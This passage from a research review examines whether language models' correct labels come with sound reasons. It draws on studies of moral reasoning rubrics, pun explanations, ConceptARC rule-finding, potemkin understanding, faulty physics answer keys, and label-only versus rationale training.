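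The other part of Zhu and Lazar's argument concerns the wording of the rubrics. They paired the philosophers' criteria with models' criteria making the same or a closely related point, then applied both to the same responses. The responses met the philosophers' version 81% of the time and the models' version 89% of the time. The philosophers' criteria often demanded more, for example that a solution be both "suitable and humane".

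Under MoReBench's own instructions, criteria should reflect what most good responses would include. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria against that rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its proposed changes. They rewrote 44% of the criteria, which raised the average score from 70.9 to 89.3. Every model gained 17 to 21 points, and the top three and bottom three stayed in the same order.

A more general criterion is easier to meet, so the higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate. The two models that revised the rubrics were also among the models tested. But the experiment does show that scores depend heavily on the rubric's wording, so a score of 70 doesn't mean that 30% of the moral reasoning was bad. Zhu and Lazar also point out that they had no free-form analyses written by people for comparison, and that the rubrics don't test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations.

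### Mature language and the actions that go with it

A model can use the language of careful moral thought without reasoning carefully. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looks for this in more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife.

LLM judges assigned each response to one of the six stages in Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. People appeal to punishment and self-interest at stages 1 and 2, social expectations and rules at stages 3 and 4, and abstract principles such as human rights at stages 5 and 6. The judges placed 86% of the models' responses at stages 5 and 6, compared with about 20% for people.

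Larger models scored somewhat higher, but size accounted for only about 5% of the variation. Every model averaged between 5.00 and 6.00, and the smallest, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. High-minded language is therefore nearly useless for distinguishing strong moral reasoners from weak ones.

Kasat and colleagues also compared the stage of the reasoning with the action the model recommended. The two were usually consistent, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave stage 5 or 6 reasoning but recommended actions the researchers considered more typical of stage 3 or 4, a mismatch the researchers call "moral decoupling".

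These cases may not be contradictions. Kohlberg assigned stages according to people's reasons rather than their choices, and people at any stage can argue for or against stealing the drug, so an action by itself doesn't have a stage. The study also relied only on LLM judges, which may favour principled language. A more convincing test would have human readers judge whether each recommendation follows from the argument given for it.

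### Diagnoses and quoted evidence

Medical questions often have a known diagnosis, so experts can check the answer and the rationale separately. In a 2024 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Jin and colleagues did this for GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images, using picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-4V chose the right diagnosis 81.6% of the time, slightly more often than physicians (77.8%), but its rationale was flawed in 35.5% of the cases it got right. The model's most common fault was misreading the image.

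The reasoning was therefore sound in about 65% of correct answers. GPT-4V is several generations old, so this figure is weak evidence about current models. Still, the model matched physicians on a diagnostic quiz while often misdescribing the quiz images.

In fact-checking, a model can give its reasons by quoting the document, and researchers can compare the quotations with the passages that people marked as evidence. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to quote their evidence and then choose a label for 300 items from each of five datasets.

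The table gives GPT-4's results. The match with human evidence is an F1 score, which is high only if the model quotes most of the passages that people marked and little else.

| Dataset | Task | Match when the label was right | Match when the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | Does a comment contain a personal attack? | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| SciFact | Does a research abstract support a claim? | 0.76 | 0.11 |
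| Evidence Inference | Which of two treatments worked better? | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about a text true? | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HealthFC | Does a medical study support a health claim? | 0.37 | 0.29 |

On WikiAttack and SciFact, a wrong label almost always came with poor evidence. On MultiRC and HealthFC, the evidence was only slightly worse when the label was wrong, and the difference on HealthFC could be due to chance.

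The strong link on the first two datasets is partly a result of how they were annotated. Comments with no attack have no marked evidence, and neither do SciFact abstracts that have no bearing on the claim. If a model wrongly labels a comment as an attack, the passages it quotes are also wrong, because there are no marked passages for them to match. GPT-4's errors on WikiAttack fit this pattern. When its label was wrong, it still averaged 0.92 for finding the marked passages, but only 0.18 for quoting only those passages. "No effect" questions, for which the correct explanation is empty, raised the correlation for QUARTET in the same way.

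Gemini showed the same contrast between the first two datasets and the rest, but some of its figures are unreliable. On three datasets, its published F1 scores are higher than its precision and recall allow, so the averages probably cover different sets of items. On Evidence Inference, for example, F1 was only slightly lower when the label was wrong (0.81) than when it was right (0.83), but precision and recall both fell by at least 20 points.

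The low match between GPT-4's evidence and human-marked evidence on HealthFC may not reflect errors by GPT-4. In 150 cases, GPT-4 found little of the evidence that people had marked. Elbakian and Carton asked it about the same claims again, once with the marked passages pointed out and once with them deleted. GPT-4 was right both times in 97 of the 150 cases. They concluded that the document usually contained other usable evidence.

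GPT-4 could also have recalled the answer from its training data or guessed it. It was still right on 68% of all HealthFC items after the marked passages were deleted, only 9 points below its zero-shot accuracy on the full documents. A correct label on a well-known health question is therefore weak evidence that the model read the study correctly.

### Naming the words that make a pun

The reason behind a pun is easier to identify than the reason behind a moral or medical judgement. "I bought a boat because it was for sail" works because "sail" sounds like "sale", so anyone who understands the joke should be able to name both words. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 whether short texts contained a pun and which two words produced it. Each explanation got one point per correct word.

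They report that even the models with the best explanations gave wrong reasons for at least 20% of the puns they detected. The published averages support this on two of the three collections. If the average score is m out of 2, the average loss is 2 − m. A faulty explanation loses one or two points, so

(2 − m)/2 ≤ share of faulty explanations ≤ 2 − m

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.5 or 1.6 on a new collection of puns and on JOKER, so at least 20% to 25% of their explanations were faulty. Both averaged 1.8 on PunEval, an older and better-known collection, which means between 10% and 20% were faulty there. The models may have seen more of the PunEval jokes in training.

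Better pun detectors tended to give better explanations, but the relation was weak. Across the seven models, detection F1 and the average explanation score for detected puns correlate at 0.41 on the new collection, 0.69 on JOKER and 0.77 on PunEval when the models had to name the two words. Much of this correlation is due to Mistral, which was worst at both tasks. Without it, the correlations range from about −0.4 to 0.55. These figures are rough because the explanation scores are published to only one decimal place.

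Zangari and Marcuzzo also ruined 200 puns by replacing the key word. In "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", for example, they replaced "dragon" with "wyvern", "brag gone" or "tick". With the prompt that worked best for it, DeepSeek-R1 recognised 99.8% of the original puns but correctly rejected only 10.5% of the altered sentences in which a similar-sounding phrase replaced the key word. Its near-perfect score on real puns mostly reflects how readily it answers "yes".

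The explanations of these false puns show how a model can justify almost any label. One model explained "wyvern" as a play on "wizen", meaning to dry up. Nothing in the sentence suggests drying, and annotators saw no similarity between the words. Native speakers examined 80 wrong answers from GPT-4o, of which 66 relied on a meaning that the context didn't support.

### Reasoning in other languages and scripts

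If a model can justify almost any label, it helps to check whether its reasoning supports the label it chose. *Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025) checked this in about 65,000 responses to multiple-choice questions on history, politics and general facts. Six models answered in English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian and Korean. The researchers translated each response into English, removed its final answer, and asked Llama 4 Scout which option the remaining text supported. They counted the reasoning as inconsistent if Scout's choice differed from the model's own answer.

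Like rationale accuracy in ViLBias, this is a looser test than soundness, because reasoning can pass it even if its facts are false. The six models' average accuracy fell from 86% in the two Latin-script languages to 80% in the other four. Inconsistent reasoning rose from 2.7% of responses to 6.2%. The rate at least doubled for five of the six models and rose by a factor of 1.87 for Qwen2.5-72B.

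The 6-point fall in accuracy can't be compared directly with the doubling of inconsistent reasoning, because one is a difference and the other is a ratio. Wrong answers rose from about 14% to 20%, a factor of almost 1.5. Inconsistent reasoning grew faster, by a factor of about 2.3.

Ovalle and colleagues interpret the pattern as models reaching right answers through reasoning that doesn't support them. We can check this by calculating how often the reasoning behind right answers is inconsistent. If A is accuracy, t is that rate and w is the rate among wrong answers, the overall rate is A·t + (1 − A)·w. They published the overall rate, A and w, so we can solve for t. The table gives averages over the six models, with t in the last column.

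| Language | Accuracy (%) | Inconsistent, all answers (%) | Inconsistent, wrong answers (%) | Inconsistent, right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.8 | 2.4 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Spanish | 84.7 | 3.1 | 12.3 | 1.4 |
| Ukrainian | 82.1 | 3.6 | 13.9 | 1.3 |
| Arabic | 79.7 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 1.5 |
| Hindi | 78.2 | 6.2 | 21.4 | 1.9 |
| Korean | 79.6 | 10.9 | 22.5 | 7.9 |

Korean was the only language in which the reasoning behind right answers was inconsistent clearly more often than in English. In Ukrainian, Arabic and Hindi, the rate was about the same as in English or slightly higher. Most of the overall increase in inconsistent reasoning in those three languages came from wrong answers, which were more common and more often had reasoning that supported a different answer. The claim that models are more often right for the wrong reasons outside Latin scripts therefore depends largely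 on the Korean results.

Even the Korean result may not reflect reasoning, because a poor translation could make a good argument appear to support the wrong option. The translation check covered only 30 responses, all in Spanish. Llama 4 Scout's verdicts are also uncertain, since it chose the same option as human annotators in only 62.5% of the 24 validation cases. The comparison between languages is more informative than the exact rates.

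### Breaking the explanation but not the answer

*Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MATCHA, a method for deliberately separating a model's answer from its explanation. The model states its answer first and then explains it. An algorithm makes small changes to the question by inserting fragments of text, which it adjusts to disturb the explanation as much as possible without changing the answer. The attack succeeds if the answer is still correct but an LLM judge rejects the explanation.

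One question asked how many balloons three children have in total if they have 9, 5 and 2. After MATCHA added stray fragments to the question, DeepSeek-R1-7B still answered 16. But its explanation counted one fragment, "Amps-bal", as a fourth child with 2 balloons and reached 18. The model then flagged that this didn't match its answer.

Jiang and colleagues found that this kind of separation was significantly more common on multi-step and commonsense problems than on logic problems. A right answer to a multi-step or commonsense problem is therefore weaker evidence that the explanation will still hold if the wording changes slightly.

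The result applies to explanations written after the answer. A faulty explanation can't change an answer already given, so the answer can be right even when the explanation is wrong. Models that work through a problem before answering may behave differently, because a mistake in the working can carry over into the answer. MATCHA also searches for the most damaging changes, so its success rate doesn't show how often explanations go wrong in ordinary use.

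### Predicting the label from the reasons

The studies so far examined what a right label reveals about the reasons. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues examined what the reasons reveal about whether the label is right. They had GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro label teachers' statements in mathematics lessons, using labels such as "restating" a pupil's words and "pressing for reasoning". The models gave a short rationale for each label, and the researchers compared the labels with those of trained educators.

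They then trained a simple classifier to predict from the words of the rationale alone whether the label was right. It was correct on 81% of 6,110 rationales from lessons it hadn't seen, with an F1 of 0.83. The published figures imply that about 54% of the labels were right, so accepting every label would have given that accuracy and an F1 of about 0.70. The rationales clearly carried useful information, but the improvement over that baseline is smaller than the F1 of 0.83 suggests.

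This worked better for some types of label than for others. Classifiers trained for one label at a time scored an F1 of 0.86 for "pressing for accuracy" and 0.78 for "restating", which often show clearly in the teacher's words. They scored only 0.48 for "pressing for reasoning" and 0.46 for getting pupils to relate to one another's ideas, which take more interpretation. Part of this gap may come from a larger share of wrong labels in the harder categories, since F1 also depends on how often the labels are right.

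The classifier learned which words accompany correct and incorrect labels, rather than judging whether a rationale was sound. For instance, "verbatim" and "exactly" usually accompany a correct "restating" label, while "clarify" and "rephrase" suggest that the teacher did something else. Rationales for wrong labels also contained more hedging and were usually longer.

Correct rationales contained more causal words such as "because" than incorrect ones (0.18 versus 0.12 per 100 words), but the difference is too small to help a reader tell them apart. At the higher rate, only about one in 28 correct rationales of about 20 words would contain such a word.

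### Which tasks separate labels from reasons

Classification accuracy is least informative about a model's reasoning when the model can get the label without using the relevant evidence. A model can correctly label real puns by habitually answering "yes", and can judge many health claims from general medical knowledge without using the study in question. Deleting the evidence or ruining the pun exposes these shortcuts, because a model that relied on the evidence or the wordplay should change its answer.

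Label accuracy and the quality of reasons match more closely when a particular passage or word decides the answer, as when a model has to identify personal attacks in comments or teachers repeating a pupil's exact words. Some of this match may come from the scoring, as it does when one of the labels requires an empty list of evidence.

Accuracy tends to be a weaker guide to reasoning quality on tasks that need more interpretation, as the classroom labels and MATCHA's commonsense problems suggest. But such tasks also tend to allow several good reasons, and a study that compares rationales with a single reference can't distinguish a bad reason from a good one that the reference leaves out. This makes accuracy look like a weaker guide than it is. In ethics, disagreement among people accounts for most of the apparent gap between models and people.

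## Sound explanations that come with wrong answers

Label accuracy overstates a model's reasoning when the model gives the right answer for a bad reason, but it can also understate it. Video-R1 reasoned fairly well about robots despite having the lowest answer score of the nine models tested. Models also sometimes answered questions about long recordings well only when they had no options to choose from.

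Label accuracy can understate the quality of a model's reasoning. The model may find the right rule but make a mistake applying it, or it may be able to explain a concept but not use it. The benchmark may also have a wrong answer key or misleading options. The cause matters because a user can still use the model's working if it only made a mistake applying the rule, but a correct definition is little help to someone who needs the concept applied.

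### Finding the rule behind a coloured grid

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced ConceptARC, a set of visual analogy puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before a change and one after. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside", and their designers meant them to be easy for people.

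In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models for both the final grid and the rule in words. In one puzzle, the correct rule is to remove the top and bottom shapes. Claude Sonnet 4 gave that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for each colour, and remove the first two. This happens to fit all the examples, but it led to a wrong grid. The rule from OpenAI's o3 was to remove all the smallest shapes, which doesn't fit the examples.

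The researchers classified Claude's rule as intended, Gemini's as correct but unintended, and o3's as incorrect. On a sample of 192 rules, pairs of annotators agreed on the category 85% of the time on average.

Each model attempted 480 test grids as text, with numbers for colours, and again as images. The table covers the runs where the models could use Python. The last two columns, calculated from the published percentages, show the cases where the grid and the rule disagree.

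| Model | Input | Right grid (%) | Intended rule (%) | Right grid, no intended rule (%) | Wrong grid, intended rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | text | 75.6 | 57.3 | 20.6 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | text | 60.4 | 46.0 | 16.7 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | text | 55.0 | 57.5 | 10.8 | 13.3 |
| o3 | images | 29.2 | 40.0 | 8.8 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | images | 5.8 | 23.5 | 1.3 | 19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | images | 6.9 | 14.4 | 2.9 | 10.4 |

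With images, accuracy understated the quality of the rules for all three models, by 8 to 18 points. R exceeded A in the identity because the models produced more wrong grids with an intended rule than right grids without one.

Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can substantially overestimate models' abstract reasoning when the input is text. On these figures, it does so by 18 points for o3 and 14 points for Gemini, but not for Claude. Claude lost some marks for writing correct grids in the wrong format. Accepting those grids would raise its accuracy to 59.2%, slightly above its rule score.

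The result for text also depends on what counts as a good rule. An unintended rule fits every example the model saw, and the researchers don't call such rules incorrect. If they count as sound, the rule scores for text rise to 86% for o3, 72% for Claude and 68% for Gemini, and accuracy then understates the quality of all three models' rules. The stricter standard is reasonable because a rule based on arbitrary colour numbers can fail on the next grid, as Gemini's did. But under that standard, accuracy overstates how well models find the abstractions that people use, which is a narrower matter than whether their reasoning is valid.

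People found the intended rules more often than o3 did. When people got the grid right, 91% of the rules that the researchers could classify were intended, compared with 73% for o3 with text. The researchers didn't collect rules from people who got the grid wrong, so their data can't show how often people understand a puzzle and still fail it.

*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, also used ConceptARC. One model attempted 160 puzzles three times each, and a second model graded only the reasoning. The answer and the reasoning disagreed in 38% of the 480 evaluations. That figure combines right answers from flawed reasoning with wrong answers despite sound understanding, so it can't show whether accuracy overstated or understated the quality of the model's reasoning. For o3, the total mismatch was similar with text (23%) and images (28%), but most of the text mismatches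 were of one kind and most of the image mismatches were of the other.

### Slips in applying the rule

Many of the failures with images came from misreading the picture. Beger and colleagues found visual errors in 49% of o3's responses, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. The models misjudged the size of a grid, placed objects slightly out of position or confused the colour numbers. A model that makes such an error can state the right rule and still produce the wrong grid.

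Slips also occur in tasks without images. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave five models chains of true-or-false operations, some with invented names such as BLIF, and a table defining each operation. On chains of seven operations, Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong, even though every step was correct in all 31. Typically, Claude reached "True" in the last step and then answered "False".

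When the researchers showed these chains to Claude in new conversations and asked what the last step produced, it gave the right value all 31 times, so a reader who ignored the final line would have got the right answer. The problem was narrow, since GPT-4o and o3-mini made no errors on chains of that length and Claude made only five on chains of eight. In a separate run, instructing Claude to look up each step in the table cut its errors from 34 in 300 to none.

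Stronger models still make this kind of mistake. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asked for the sum of three symmetry factors. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128, but then reported the sum of their reciprocals, 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128. A grader who checked only the answer would have given it no credit, even though its physics would have earned most of the credit.

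A model may also abandon a correct conclusion under pressure. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested whether adversarial follow-up messages could make models change their answers. When Qwen3-32B changed its answer on one question set, its written reasoning still reached the right answer about 51% of the time, compared with 13% with its reasoning mode off.

Slips are harder to identify from scores alone. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles, with ten test grids each, for *ConceptARC at Scale*. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model that had the right rule and never slipped would solve all ten. The partial successes could come from slips, or from unintended rules that work on only some grids.

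The results on the new puzzles also cast doubt on one explanation for the slips. Beger and colleagues suggest that models struggle to write out complex grids. Their evidence is that o3, given the puzzles as text, solved 80% of the counting puzzles, whose answers are often small, but only 47% of those that require cleaning up a whole grid. On the new puzzles, Qwen3.5-27B did better at cleaning up, solving 59% of those puzzles and 33% of the counting ones. The models and puzzles differ, but the size of the answer evidently isn't the only difficulty.

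### Defining a concept without being able to use it

A model can also explain an idea correctly in general and then misapply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. In the paper's main example, GPT-4o correctly explains that an ABAB rhyme scheme alternates its rhymes. But when asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chooses one that doesn't rhyme. When then asked whether the word rhymes, it correctly answers that it doesn't.

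The definition of potemkin understanding starts from how exams work. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions can expose the error. A keystone is a minimal set of such questions. A model has potemkin understanding if its verdict f(x) on whether x is a valid use of the concept matches the correct verdict f\*(x) for every x in the keystone, but differs from it for some other x. An exam that works for people can fail for models because a model may misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would.

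In practice, the researchers used a single keystone question, which asked the model to define the concept. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to say whether an example fitted the concept, produce an example, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

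After models gave a correct definition, their published "potemkin rates" were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. The researchers doubled the classification error rate so that 1 would equal chance, since guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right. The models therefore misclassified about 28% of the examples. The other two rates are not doubled, so the models failed 40% of those tasks.

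These results depend on the assumption that a correct definition demonstrates understanding. The definition of a haiku appears in many texts, and a model can reproduce it from memory. If it does, a later failure to use the concept shows only that the first question was too easy, not that the model has a strange kind of understanding. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline.

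Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a simulation, they extended the keystone to require several correct classifications as well as the definition, but passing it still didn't reliably predict success on further questions. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten more questions right. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would manage that only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so the low scores partly reflect a demanding criterion. The researchers also argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes, but they support this with examples and didn't test people.

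The study gives good evidence that a fluent definition of a concept is a poor guide to whether these models could apply it. It gives weaker evidence that the models reasoned better than their labels suggested, because a general definition isn't an argument about the example being labeled.

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested a related skill, whether models can spot falsified definitions. GPT-5.2 detected about 96% of them whether or not its reasoning mode was on. Its explanations were almost always correct with the mode on but contained some mistakes with it off, a difference the detection score doesn't capture. The models didn't have to apply the terms, so the test can't show whether the gap between explaining terms and applying them has closed.

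### Producing good answers and recognising them

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models can produce good work without being equally able to understand it. The researchers compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. For each task, the models wrote answers, which human raters judged, and separately chose answers from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. Both models showed this pattern on seven.

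The paradox is that a model is worse at choosing answers than a person who writes equally well would be. The model may still score higher on choosing than on writing. The image models in the study, for instance, were better at choosing than at generating, but they chose less accurately than people.

Later results differ by task. In *GuessBench* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash produced an acceptable picture of a requested Minecraft construction 80% of the time but identified only 40% of players' constructions. The tasks differ in difficulty, since many pictures of a castle would be acceptable but a guess has to match one answer. In mathematics and coding, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) found a strong correlation across models between solving problems and spotting errors in reasoning.

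Newer reasoning models also judge some of their own work more consistently. Mancoridis and colleagues had models write an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later say which it was. Halving the reported scores, which are doubled, gives contradiction rates of 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini. But *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found that reasoning models can still be very poor at evaluating solutions that combine a valid answer with invalid steps, possibly because they can easily reach the answer themselves.

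Models can also give wrong answers to questions they are able to reason about correctly. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) tested models on questions with impossible premises, such as one in which a player holds more club cards than a set contains. Models could often identify the fault when asked to look for one, but many did the arithmetic and gave an answer when asked only the question.

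### Wrong answer keys and misleading options

Benchmarks sometimes mark correct answers wrong. Ansari and colleagues had physicists review questions from six physics benchmarks. On four of these, the reviewers examined 250 questions for which the original grading had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol wrong. They attributed 143 of the failures to a defective question or reference answer, 95 to the grader, and only 12 to the model.

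One grader rejected P/(3√6) as the tension in a rope because the answer key listed √6·P/18, which is the same quantity. Other questions left out a convention needed to determine the answer. After reviewers repaired 29 of the 50 questions on a condensed matter physics benchmark and removed one, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader.

The audit mainly concerned final answers, so it doesn't prove that the reasoning behind the 238 wrongly rejected cases was sound. Ambiguous questions may have had no single right answer. But the audit does show that being marked wrong on these benchmarks was very weak evidence of bad physics. As a model improves, its own errors become rarer while the faulty items stay, so the benchmark accounts for a larger share of the remaining "errors".

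Right answers with bad reasons could be much more common than this in older and weaker models. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) examined 55 of ChatGPT's chains of reasoning about whether one sentence follows from another. About 24% reached the right label through wrong reasoning. The researchers found only one case in which the reasoning made sense but the answer didn't match the reference label.

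Even when the answer key is correct, the wrong options can be close enough to the right one to hide what a model can do. *The Generative AI Paradox* tested this with news summaries. GPT-4 chose the correct summary 100% of the time when the alternatives were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People stayed accurate in both cases. GPT-4's low score on the harder version shows a weakness in telling summaries apart, but it is a poor measure of how well GPT-4 can write one.

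## Training experiments: what instruction tuning and label training do to the reasons

When one model both answers and explains better than another, the cause could be its size, its training data or many other differences. Comparing successive versions of a product, as in the solution-hacking study, has the same problem because developers change many things between releases. A training experiment compares copies of one model that differ only in how the researchers trained them. If a copy's labels improve but its reasons don't, then training can raise accuracy without improving reasoning.

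Researchers train the copies in three main ways. In label-only training, the model learns from questions paired with their correct labels. In rationale training, each example also includes a written explanation, usually from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes rewarded responses more likely. The reward often depends only on the final answer, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether the reasoning behind it is good or bad.

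### Why the gap might narrow

In ViLBias, further training cut the gap between label accuracy and rationale accuracy from 11.6 to 6.1 points for one model. There are at least three possible explanations for a drop like this:

- Better reasoning: the model has become better at finding and weighing evidence.
- Learned style: the model has learned what an acceptable explanation looks like, so graders accept more of its rationales although its judgement is no better.
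- Better format-following: the model now gives a label and an explanation in the requested form, so fewer responses fail for reasons unrelated to their content.

Format, style and reasoning can all improve at once, but the improvements should produce different results. If only the format has improved, the gain should disappear when the grader accepts odd formats. If only the style has improved, the rationales for wrong labels should become about as convincing as those for right ones. If the reasoning has improved, the model should also do better on unfamiliar tasks, and its answer should depend on the evidence it cites.

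### Training with and without rationales

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* A model receives an image and a message, such as "Make coffee at home", and classifies the image as persuasive or not. The labels come from people's ratings, and the researchers dropped images on which the raters disagreed too much. They trained four small vision-language models on about 820 examples and tested them on about 200 others with messages that weren't in the training data.

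For rationale training, larger models wrote the explanations after seeing the correct label. Some prompts asked them to include evidence against their conclusion, and some asked about details while others asked about the whole scene. The table gives averages over the four models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on persuasive and unpersuasive images, so guessing scores 50%.

| Training | Balanced accuracy (%) | Rationale fits the image (%) | Rationale supports the model's label (%) | Confidence falls when the cited evidence is weakened (%) |
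|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, label only | 60.2 | – | – | – |
| None, rationale first | 56.5 | 61.5 | 90.3 | 75.1 |
| Labels | 73.3 | – | – | – |
| Labels and rationales | 74.5 | 79.3 | 99.1 | 65.7 |
| Reward for the right label | 65.8 | 67.6 | 91.8 | 59.2 |

Training on labels alone raised accuracy by 13 points, and adding rationales preserved that gain. But the label-only models lost 5.5 to 9.4 points of balanced accuracy when asked to explain before answering. LLaVA-1.6 failed to write the requested rationale 86.4% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 13.4% of the time. Gemma's rationales supported its own label only 81% of the time.

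Lee and colleagues conclude that label-only training doesn't readily carry over to effective rationales. The missing rationales are mainly a format problem, since these models had learned to reply with only a label. The groundedness checks didn't cover the label-only models, so the rationales those models did write may have described the images accurately. All four models remained more accurate than untrained models that explained first, so they kept part of the benefit of label training when the format changed.

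Rationale training made the explanations fit the images much better. Format-following can't account for that, because a well-formatted description can still be false, but learned style is harder to rule out. After training, 79% of the rationales for correct labels both fitted the image and supported the label, as did 77% of those for wrong labels, up from 58% and 51%. A reader could therefore learn almost nothing from a trained model's rationale about whether its label was right. This would be expected if the model had learned a style of explanation, although a good reasoner could also give accurate reasons for a verdict that most people reject.

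The last column of the table shows how often the model became less confident in its original label when the researchers edited the image to weaken the evidence cited in the rationale. This happened 75.1% of the time before rationale training and 65.7% after. Even visible edits to irrelevant parts of the image lowered confidence about half the time. The trained models described the images better, but their labels depended somewhat less on what they described.

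One result does suggest that rationale training can improve reasoning. Before training, the models sometimes labeled an image persuasive merely because it showed something related to the message, such as a coffee machine for "Make coffee at home". Training reduced the share of Phi-3.5-Vision's "persuasive" labels based on this shortcut from 65% to 26%. The share also fell for Qwen and LLaVA, but rose from 1.8% to 4.4% for Gemma.

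### Right labels based on the wrong part of a picture

Label-only training can also change the evidence a model uses. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this in CLIP and similar models, which classify a picture by matching it with category names. These models write no explanations, so the researchers used heatmaps that estimate how much each part of the picture contributed to the score for the correct category. They counted the evidence as valid if at least half of the heatmap's total weight fell on the object.

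They defined two metrics:

prediction trustworthiness = right labels with valid evidence / all right labels

inference reliability = right labels with valid evidence / all labels with valid evidence

The first measure is s, with the heatmap in place of a written rationale. The second is how often the model is right when the heatmap highlights the object. The table shows both, averaged over four models and four sets of pictures.

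| Training | Accuracy (%) | Prediction trustworthiness (%) | Inference reliability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 71.3 | 56.7 |
| Final layer only | 72.5 | 64.8 | 75.7 |
| Same method as in CLIP's original training | 81.0 | 68.0 | 81.7 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.6 | 67.0 | 83.5 |

Every trained version was more accurate than the original, but prediction trustworthiness fell in 40 of the 48 comparisons. For example, in one picture labelled "hat", training increased the model's response to the person's body and the background. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned shortcuts because the training rewarded correct labels regardless of the evidence.

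A model can give more well-founded answers overall even when s falls. For one CLIP model on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures, standard fine-tuning reduced s from 87% to 83%, but accuracy rose so much that the share of all pictures given a right label with valid evidence increased from 55% to 67%. Some of the fall in s may have occurred because the pictures the model newly got right were harder, for instance because the object was small.

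Most of the rise in inference reliability, which Wang and colleagues treat as a strength of fine-tuning, reflects higher accuracy. In every row of the table, inference reliability is only 1 to 3 points higher than accuracy. The two would be equal if looking at the object made no difference to whether the label was right.

The models wrote nothing, so neither learned style nor format-following can explain these results. The heatmap is the weak point because it only estimates what influenced the model, and the background can be legitimate evidence, as water is for a boat.

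### When rationales help and when they hurt

If rationale training improves more than style, it should help models with tasks they haven't trained on. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, using 34 Chinese datasets for tasks such as identifying a writer's stance. Hunyuan-turbo, a commercial model from Tencent, wrote about 250,000 rationales for these datasets. The researchers trained Qwen models on every type of task except one, then tested them on the type they had left out. The table shows the average scores across four such tests.

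| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained on labels | Trained on labels and rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.3 | 35.8 | 43.9 |
| 1.8 billion | 40.7 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 62.0 | 73.2 | 74.3 |

The models gave only a label in these tests, so a better writing style couldn't raise their scores. Learning the format probably doesn't explain the difference between the last two columns either, because label-only training also teaches the format. The models evidently learned something about the tasks from the rationales. But the benefit was small for the largest model, which gained 11 of its 12 points from labels alone.

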